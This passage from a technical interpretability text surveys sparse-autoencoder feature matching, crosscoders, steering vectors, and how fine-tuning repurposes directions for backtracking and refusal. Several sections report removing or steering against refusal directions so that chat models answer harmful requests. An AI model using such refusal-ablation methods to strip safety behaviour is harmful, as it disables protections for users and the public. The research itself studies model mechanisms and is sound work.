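| 14.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

At a strength of 14.1, lowering either potency or efficacy halves the effect. At 100, lowering efficacy still halves it, but lowering potency barely changes it.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how the effect of steering varies with its strength in six models, comparing ordinary chat with prompts that make the model act as a tool-using agent. The weights and the steering vector are the same in both settings, so any difference must come from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one vector reached half its maximum effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strength needed for half the maximum effect instead rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting.

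Pinto also calculated the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect, which researchers often report at a single strength. In all five cases in this analysis, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Moving the curve along the strength axis fitted the data better than rescaling its height in all five cases, and in four of five when Pinto excluded the highest strengths. The fitted maxima were nearly equal, but Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was the same, because steering away from refusal ends at zero refusals regardless of how many there were at the start.

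This is good evidence that the activations alone can change how much steering a model needs, but it doesn't identify a simple threshold. In three of the five cases, the curve changed shape as well as shifting. Activations were about 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in every case, so their length alone can't explain why the half-maximum rose for Llama and fell for other models. How far the activations already pointed along the steering vector also differed between settings, but for Llama this difference predicted a decrease. The evidence for Llama's increase is fragile, because its confidence interval includes zero when the highest steering strengths are excluded.

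Two models may also differ in their weights. If fine-tuning halves a component's weight on $d$, every dose must double to have the same effect, so the EC50 doubles and the maximum stays the same. A higher EC50 can therefore come from either a moved threshold or a weaker readout. In principle the curves differ, because a moved threshold shifts the whole curve by a constant amount, while a weaker readout stretches it by a constant factor. In the neuron example, the shift removes all of the effect of adding 0.05 but only a fifth of the effect of adding 0.5. Halving the weight would remove half of the effect in both cases.

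These patterns blur when many neurons are at different distances from their thresholds, as happened earlier with the average over texts. In that case, measuring the curve again after exchanging activations between the models, as in the test for a changed readout, can distinguish the two explanations.

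## Features that split or merge between dictionaries

A dictionary latent often covers several related features or only part of one, depending on the dictionary's size and sparsity, although the previous sections treated each direction as a single feature. A transferred latent that covers several features can reconstruct the new model's activations well and still hide a difference between those features.

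### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a dictionary of 512 latents for a one-layer language model had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same model had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The letter and digit latents promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promoted further digits much less. The tokeniser joins adjacent digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The latents that result from a split can therefore differ in their effects as well as in the texts that activate them.

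*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple split in Gemma 2 2B, where one dictionary has separate latents for tokens that start with "l" and with "L". Such splits do little harm, because a researcher can easily find both latents. Chanin and colleagues were more concerned about feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover and a more specific latent activates instead.

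Chanin and colleagues' main example is a latent that activates on tokens starting with "s". It does not activate on "short", although a linear probe detects the first letter of that token and the model can spell it. Instead, a different latent activates, one that responds to variants of the word "short". This latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the latent is about five times as active, so it writes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent (set it to zero), the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

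The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions $d_S$ and $d_{short}$ at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | General latent writes | "Short" latent writes | Active latents on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $d_S$ | $d_{short}$ | 2 |
| Absorbed | $d_S$ | $d_S + d_{short}$ | 1 |

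The absorbed version uses one fewer active latent each time the word occurs. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only with another. They reproduced absorption in an artificial dataset with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four, but when one occurred only with another, it absorbed the more general one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

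Absorption can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose fine-tuning changed how later layers use first letters. A researcher who ablates the general "starts with s" latent in both models would see the change on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", where that latent doesn't fire. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that both models use the first letter of "short" in the same way.

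### An average of two opposite parts

A general latent can also miss a difference because it averages over it. Suppose the transferred dictionary has a single "number" latent with direction $(1, 0)$, while the new model represents even and odd numbers as

$$\text{even} = (0.9,\ 0.436) \qquad\qquad \text{odd} = (0.9,\ -0.436)$$

Both vectors have length one. At a strength of 0.9, the latent captures $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the squared length of each. But a later component may read the second coordinate and treat even and odd numbers oppositely:

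| Activation | Input to a reader along $(1, 0)$ | Input to a reader along $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even number | 0.9 | 0.436 |
| Odd number | 0.9 | −0.436 |
| Reconstruction of either | 0.9 | 0 |

The second reader receives no signal from the reconstruction, so adding or removing the number latent during a run doesn't affect it. An experimenter would conclude that this reader has nothing to do with numbers, although it distinguishes even from odd numbers perfectly.

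The vector $(0.9, 0)$ is halfway between "even" and "odd". To first order, adding it has the average of their effects. If the effects are equal and opposite, they cancel. If "even" raises a score by 3 and "odd" raises it by 1, the latent raises it by 2.

Unexplained variance may give little warning. If a tenth of the tokens are numbers, half of them even, and all other activations are zero, the latent leaves

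$$\frac{0.19}{1 - 0.81 \times 0.1} \approx 0.21$$

of the variance unexplained. This equals the best result in Kissane and colleagues' 2024 comparison. On text consisting only of numbers, the figure would be 1, because all the remaining variation is between even and odd. Measuring the fit only on tokens where a latent is active, with their own mean subtracted, can therefore reveal a problem that the overall figure hides.

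The old model may have represented even and odd numbers exactly as the new model does. If the old model's later layers read only $(1, 0)$, one latent was enough to describe how they used numbers. Post-training could then add a component that reads $(0, 1)$, making the old latent too coarse even though the activations hadn't changed.

Larger dictionaries can have the opposite problem. If even and odd numbers have separate latents, a researcher who ablates only one would see the effect on just half of the numbers. Similarly, a refusal direction may be spread over many latents, none of which can replace it alone.

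### Rotating the dictionary

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof that reconstruction alone does not determine the latents. It concerns a simplified, linear autoencoder with $k$ latents. The columns of $W$ are the decoder directions, which have length one and are at right angles to one another. The latents are $z = W^T h$, and the reconstruction is $W W^T h$. Now rotate the dictionary by any $k \times k$ rotation $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

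$$W'W'^T = W Q Q^T W^T = W W^T$$

and every reconstruction stays the same. The latents, however, become $z' = Q^T z$. If $Q$ is a rotation by 45°, a feature that used to activate one latent with strength 1 now has a strength of about 0.71 on one latent and $-0.71$ on another. Each new latent mixes two old ones, so it no longer means what either did.

A probe that uses all the latents can compensate. For any probe with weights $a$,

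$$a^T z = (Q^T a)^T z'$$

so a probe with weights $Q^T a$ makes the same predictions from the rotated latents. A probe restricted to one or two latents usually can't do this.

Real SAEs cannot be rotated this freely, because they have too many latents for all the decoder directions to be at right angles and because the sparsity penalty limits rotation. In the 45° example, the rotated dictionary needs two active latents instead of one, and one of them would have to be negative, which is impossible for a JumpReLU latent with a positive threshold. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for some dictionaries than for others that span the same space, but the dictionary with the lower penalty may not match what later layers use, as absorption shows.

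Some ambiguity can remain despite the sparsity penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, while the other twenty shared a plane. SAEs trained from different random starting weights (seeds) recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time, but latents for the twenty had only about a 0.25 probability of reappearing in another run.

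Gupte and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence from language models. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation, and trained controls on real text for the same number of steps. An SAE from before this training fit the later generations progressively worse than it fit the controls. Training the SAE further on each generation's activations removed most of this gap in reconstruction.

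In Pythia, however, probes that used only the best few latents still did worse than in the control, while probes that used all the latents did about as well. The information had spread over more latents. A rotation would cause this, but the language model itself may also have spread the information. There was no lasting loss of this kind in Gemma. Each lineage was a single training run, and the changes were severe. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of its control.

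### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn the same latents, as they would if reconstruction and sparsity together determined the latents. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

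Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among Pythia SAEs trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. SAEs that use a ReLU with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the activations) agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

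Two dictionaries trained separately on a base model and its chat version would differ in many latents even if the two models were identical. Reusing one model's dictionary on the other avoids this problem.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement with a looser criterion that compares only decoder directions. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable latents raised the next-token loss only modestly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to account for how rarely the unstable ones are active. A few unstable latents could still be important, since this is an average effect.

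The directions of the unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in different runs, which suggests that each SAE divides a shared region differently. However, this region's effective dimension is about 60% of the stream's, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so it is large enough to restrict the unstable latents only loosely.

With more training data, more of an SAE's latents match those of a reference SAE, but this agreement improves more slowly than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

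Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents converge as the data grows, provided that four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The measured loss approaches the true loss as the sample grows.
- Training finds the best dictionary for its data.
- The best dictionary is unique except for the order of its latents.

At least one condition seems to fail in practice, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found that about 8% of latents were unstable after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which would violate the third condition. The shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that the fourth condition fails.

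### Combining latents instead of matching them

A latent with no single counterpart may still correspond to a combination of several. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. If $D$ contains the decoder directions at the first layer, $E$ the encoder directions at the next, and $J$ is now the Jacobian of just the block between them, the graph is

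$$G = E\,J\,D$$

Suppose one can write every direction in dictionary A as a combination of directions in dictionary B, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. Then

$$G_A = N E_B\,J\,D_B M = N\,G_B\,M$$

and B's graph determines A's exactly, without any one-to-one matching.

Li trained SAEs from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and measured how much of one graph could be rebuilt from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Matching single latents scored 0.22, while using sparse combinations scored 0.57. A single direction was enough for only 20% of the decoder directions, so most latents in one dictionary correspond to mixtures of latents in the other.

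Much of the remaining loss comes from the rule that decides which latents are active. For the part of the graph between A's active latents, sparse combinations recovered 0.85 when they could use all of B's latents, but only 0.47 when limited to those active in B. Restoring the 10% of B's inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of this drop. The two dictionaries contained similar information but placed different latents just above the cutoff.

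These crossings also affect the model's output less than they affect the dictionary's latents. In a public pair of SAEs for the same layers, Li set one latent to zero at a time. When the selection of active latents changed, newly activated latents made up 33% of the squared change in the next layer's latents. They accounted for only 8% of the effect on the output in a test of whether the model prefers the verb form that agrees with its subject. This is another reason to doubt that an SAE's thresholds match the model's own.

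All the dictionaries in this experiment describe one model, so $J$ is the same in both graphs. Between two models, the graphs would be $E_A J_A D_A$ and $E_B J_B D_B$, and a mismatch could come from the dictionaries or from the models. Matching single latents recovers only 0.22 even within the same model, so a similar score between a base model and its fine-tuned version would not be evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

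### Shared concepts that look new

A crosscoder is meant to avoid this matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$. If the base direction shrinks to zero, the latent appears to represent something that exists only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, which for each latent is proportional to

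$$f_j\,\big(\lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert\big)$$

This penalty causes two problems. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base direction all the way to zero. Take a latent with $f_j = 1$ and a concept with strength $s$ in the base model. The best length $b$ for the base direction minimises $(s - b)^2 + \lambda b$, which gives

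$$b = \max\big(0,\ s - \lambda/2\big)$$

Any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ in the base model gets no base direction at all, even though the base model represents it.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents in the two models. For example, it can use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with a direction of length 1, instead of one shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model. At the same activation, the penalty is 2 either way, so using the shared latent does not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

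To detect these artefacts, they found the scale at which each apparently chat-only latent best explains the activations of the base model and of the chat model, then compared the two scales. If the latent helps to explain what the crosscoder missed in the base model, shrinkage is likely. If it helps to explain the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, other latents already represent the concept there. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed these tests.

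A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of texts, largely avoided the problem. It does not penalise the length of the decoder directions, and a decoupled concept uses two of the limited number of latents it keeps instead of one.

Minder and colleagues also tested the latents' effects by adding their chat directions to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. For the second to tenth tokens of each response, adding all the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents removed 78% of the difference. Among its 3,176 most chat-specific latents, ranked by decoder length, adding the more chat-specific half removed 50% and adding the other half removed 6%. In the original crosscoder, decoder length did not identify the more important latents.

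This is good evidence that the BatchTopK latents capture changes that the chat model's later layers use. But every run used the chat model's later layers, so the test can't show whether those layers use a concept differently than the base model's later layers do. A crosscoder would classify a latent as shared if its direction was the same in both models, even if post-training had reversed its effect. Minder and colleagues also note that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different texts.

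### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Even within one model, the texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B separately on what activates them and what effect they have. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if passed directly to the output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list rose, weighted by rank.

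Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, they tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

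A latent with a low output score can still have a causal role. A latent in an early layer may feed a computation whose result is very different from the latent's own list of tokens, as when "primary" leads to "school". Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent, in layer 3, clearly affected how the model named first letters.

Arad and colleagues then kept only latents with high output scores, which roughly doubled how often steering produced words from the latents' lists. This test is partly circular, since the output score uses the same lists. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a better check. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Earlier published SAE scores on this benchmark were 0.191 and 0.140, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement over them.

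Other selection methods have similar limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents with directions similar to a probe's steered about equally well, so the paper suggests adding split latents to the selection. The decoder directions help only somewhat. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the density of neighbouring directions to predict how much steering a latent needs, with rank correlations of at most 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, density predicted whether a latent could steer at all, but not how much steering the responsive latents needed.

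Checking that a transferred latent is active on the expected texts tests only what activates it, not how it affects the model's output. (Under a fitted map, it also matters whether the latent is semantic or structural.) The output score takes one forward pass per latent, so researchers can easily measure it again in the new model.

### Two dictionaries or two models

Most of the evidence for splitting, absorption and unstable latents comes from one model at a time.

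| Study | Language models compared | Dictionaries compared | Effects on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | None | None (latents within each dictionary) | Ablation of single latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | None | Different seeds | None |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | None | Different seeds | Average next-token loss |
| Ghosh and colleagues | None | Different amounts of data | Whole dictionaries or groups of latents |
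| Li | None | Different seeds | Estimated effects on the next layer |
| Arad and colleagues | None | None (latents within each dictionary) | Steering with single latents |
| Gupte and colleagues | Five generations and controls | Original and fine-tuned SAE | None (probes only) |
| Minder and colleagues | Base and chat | Two kinds of crosscoder | The chat model's later layers only |

Only the last two studies compare language models, and neither measures how the later layers of both models respond to the same latent. The evidence that dictionaries divide features differently is strong, but none of these experiments shows a fine-tuned model responding differently to the parts of a transferred latent, as in the example of even and odd numbers.

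*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines a measure that researchers could adapt for this. In an image encoder, the test ablates a latent, then ablates its match from another seed, and compares the resulting changes in the output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The result is 0 if the two ablations have the same effect and 1 if the second has no effect. With one dictionary and two language models, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ would be the effects of ablating the same latent in each model.

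One would need to ablate the separate even and odd latents from a larger dictionary, because the reader along $(0, 1)$ does not respond to the general latent. In an old model that reads only $(1, 0)$, ablating the relevant latent on an even or an odd number lowers the reader's input by 0.9. For the new model's reader along $(0, 1)$, ablating the even latent lowers the input by 0.436, and ablating the odd latent raises it by the same amount.

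## Fine-tuning that gives an existing direction a new use

Researchers often say that fine-tuning "repurposes" a direction, but they use the word for three different changes. The direction may become active on new texts while later layers respond to it as before. It may stay active on the same texts but gain a new effect. Or its existing effect may become stronger.

Suppose the direction has strength $a$ on a text, and each unit of it raises the model's tendency towards some behaviour by $g$. Its contribution is then $a\,g$. With made-up numbers, the changes look like this:

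| Change | Strength $a$, before → after | Effect per unit $g$, before → after | Contribution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 6 |
| New effect | 3 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 6 |
| Stronger effect | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 6 |

The fine-tuned model has the same values in every row, so experiments on that model alone cannot show which change occurred. A researcher has to measure the direction's strength on the same texts in both models, then add one unit of the direction to each model and compare the results.

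Changed weights and crossed thresholds can each produce any of these changes. Either can alter how later layers respond to the direction, or make the earlier neurons that write it active on new texts. Evidence that a direction has been repurposed is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

### A direction that makes only the fine-tuned model backtrack

The clearest evidence for a new effect comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025), which studies backtracking using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A reasoning model backtracks when it leaves one line of thought for another, often after writing "Wait".

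The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences. Ward and colleagues ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these texts. For each model, they computed a steering vector by taking the average activation at layer 10 shortly before the marked sentences and subtracting the average over the whole dataset. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

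They added each vector to each model during generation and counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared. Both vectors reliably made the reasoning model backtrack, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that both vectors capture the same representation. The agreement is far above chance, since random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by 72% of that length. The main result does not depend on the similarity, because the same base-derived vector went into both models, so the different outcomes must come from the models.

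The base model's vector comes from its activations on texts it did not generate. Its activations before a backtracking sentence could therefore reflect something in the text, such as signs of doubt, that the base model represents but does not respond to by backtracking.

To check that the vector was special, Ward and colleagues compared it with five other additions to the reasoning model's activations:

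- the average activation
- random Gaussian noise
- a scaled copy of the activation itself
- a vector computed from sentences of deduction
- a vector computed from sentences that set up the problem

The backtracking vector produced clearly more "wait" than any of these.

They also tested whether the vector directly raises the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". They used the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to a vector from an earlier layer. The base-derived vector from layer 10 did not significantly raise these scores with either model's output layer. Vectors from later layers did raise them, but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through the layers between layer 10 and the output.

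### Other explanations for the backtracking result

Counting keywords is a crude way to measure backtracking. With no steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword method as backtracking. At the highest steering strength in this check, that fell to 48%, so some of the extra uses of "wait" were not followed by a change of course. Correcting for this would lower the steered rate by roughly a quarter, too little to account for a large increase. Ward and colleagues also judged flagged sentences themselves and accepted about 83% as backtracking. They found that GPT-4o sometimes put real backtracking into another category, such as estimating uncertainty.

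The keyword count is harder to trust in the base model, which might backtrack by writing "no, that's wrong" or by starting a new calculation. The count would miss both.

Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" noticeably more often, and its text seemed to stay coherent. Perhaps this model tends to backtrack whenever something disturbs its reasoning. The steering vector had a much larger effect than noise, so disturbance can explain at most part of the effect. Ward and colleagues left this question for future work.

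The most serious objection is that the base model may be unable to backtrack at all. In that case no vector could make it backtrack, and this vector's failure is weak evidence about how the base model uses the direction. The reasoning-derived vector also failed in the base model, as we would expect if that model couldn't backtrack. Fine-tuning would still have given the direction a new effect, by building a mechanism that responds to it. But this would not show that the base model uses the direction for something else, as the word "repurposed" suggests.

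A better test would have both models continue the same half-finished reasoning text, rather than asking the base model to write a whole solution. The test would measure how much the vector changes the probability that the next sentence starts with "Wait". If some other prompt or vector raised this probability in the base model but the original vector did not, the base model's inability to backtrack would no longer adequately explain the vector's failure.

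Nobody has identified what the direction does in the base model. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, and confidence is a plausible candidate. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. After each answer a model proposed, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they computed a direction from the difference between high and low ratings.

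This direction also controlled backtracking. Subtracting it raised the probability that the next word would begin a backtrack by 0.36 to 0.42, and adding it lowered that probability by 0.22 to 0.34. It worked about as well as a direction computed from backtracking, though the backtracking direction hardly changed the models' stated confidence. A base model might well represent low confidence without having learned to reconsider, which would fit Ward and colleagues' result. But all three models had already gone through reasoning training, and none was the 8B model that Ward and colleagues studied.

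The direction also explains only part of backtracking. It was active throughout the reasoning model's text, and its strength predicted backtracking poorly. The model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes did not backtrack when it was present. Moderate steering induced backtracking, but weak steering did not. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that the model combines several such signals, though a threshold in the later layers would produce the same pattern.

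Finally, they studied a single pair of models and did not trace which components respond to the vector. Swapping parts between the two models, as Laubrock did to localise changes in readout, would help identify those components. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) used such a swap and reports that the late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, raised the preference for its own answers by more than three logits even on activations from the base model. Fine-tuning can therefore change later layers in a way that has an effect even when their input is unchanged. The same experiment with a layer-10 vector would show whether the reasoning model's upper layers are enough to make the vector cause backtracking.

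### Can steering make a base model reason?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap between base models and reasoning models with steering alone, which offers some evidence on what base models can do.

For each pair of models, they used a small SAE to sort the sentences of reasoning texts into 5 to 15 categories, and trained a steering vector for each category in the base model. While the base model solved problems, they intervened wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. The SAE picked a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

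| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | Imitation | −2% |
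| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill 8B | Imitation | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill 14B | Imitation | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill 32B | Imitation | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 20% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers that it finds itself. The R1-Distill models instead learned to imitate reasoning texts written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues report averages of 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. (The second figure matches the table only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely imitating models average about 8%.)

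They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones. In terms of directions, reinforcement learning would be a case of new inputs and imitation a case of new effects. The best support comes from the 32B models, which share a base model and reach similar final accuracies, yet steering closed 68% of one gap and 20% of the other. The other rows are harder to compare because the base models or sizes differ.

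Controls in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that the content of the vectors mattered. Steering with random vectors of the same length made the model do worse than the unsteered base model. Using the right vectors with random categories reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

Still, this is weaker evidence about existing directions than the paper's title suggests. The researchers trained the vectors so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's next tokens. This training finds a vector that has a useful effect on the base model's later layers, but the base model may never produce that vector on its own. The method also relied heavily on the reasoning model to determine where to steer and which category to use.

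The Llama-3.1-8B row covers the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. Even vectors trained for this base model closed none of the gap, which makes it more plausible that the base model cannot turn any direction into backtracking. This result is not conclusive, because accuracy is not the same as backtracking, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may reflect how they trained the vectors.

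### Refusal and the drift of features

Kissane and colleagues' transfer experiments did not explain why a chat model refuses harmful requests when its base model does not. Galichin and colleagues propose feature drift, in which the old features stay useful but become active on different texts.

They first measured reconstruction in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths in each. Moving a base-model SAE to a chat model and chat text raised its unexplained variance by 7% to 8%. Switching from pretraining text to chats accounted for about 5%, and switching the model for another 2% to 3%. The transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

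They then looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Each SAE used 100 latents at a time, so the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

Low overlap is unsurprising on tokens chosen because the activations differ. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents also swap some near the cutoff after even a small shift. Without a comparison to random shifts of the same size, one can't tell how much of the change is specific to fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues point out that the SAE's error on these tokens was smaller than the distance between the two models' activations, but the selection makes this easy to achieve. For activations of equal length, a cosine below 0.9 puts the squared distance above 20% of the squared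 length, so any SAE with a squared error below 20% would pass.

The refusal experiment is more informative. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents in Gemma 2 2B whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, making one list for the base model and one for the chat model. Only 5 latents were on both lists. The researchers then combined the latents on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and steered the chat model with the two approximations.

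| Measure | Latents chosen in the base model | Latents chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | under 5% | about 50% |

Removing the chat-selected combination of latents worked as well as removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the base-selected combination had much less effect. All the latents came from the same base-model SAE, so a dictionary trained without chat-model activations contained directions that control the chat model's refusals.

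The lists differ because different latents respond to harmful requests in the two models, which is mainly evidence of new inputs. It is little evidence about whether the latents' effects also changed, because Galichin and colleagues steered only the chat model. The chat-selected combination might also make the base model refuse, in which case its effect existed before fine-tuning and only its inputs are new. It might instead do nothing in the base model, which would mean that fine-tuning changed the later layers as well.

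The change in inputs may partly reflect how the researchers measured the two models. They measured the chat model at the end of its chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens around the user's message, and the base model at a line break after the plain request, so both the token and the text before it differed. Some of the 59 latents that appear only on the chat list might also respond to harmful requests in the base model if it received the same template.

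### Recognising names, and refusing

The role of the old directions is clearer for another kind of refusal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models handle questions about people, films, cities and songs they know nothing about. Using base-model SAEs for Gemma 2, they found some latents that activate at the end of an unfamiliar name and others that activate at the end of a familiar one. For example, one latent activates on the invented basketball player "Wilson Brown" and another on "LeBron James".

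The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model already refused some of them, saying it lacked the information. Adding the latent for unknown names raised refusals to almost 100% and could make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Adding the latent for known names lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about people who do not exist. Random latents served as a control. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

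These additions were about twice as long as the residual stream, so they may have pushed the model far outside its normal range. The opposite experiment doesn't have this problem. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply, so the chat model relies on the direction for its ordinary refusals.

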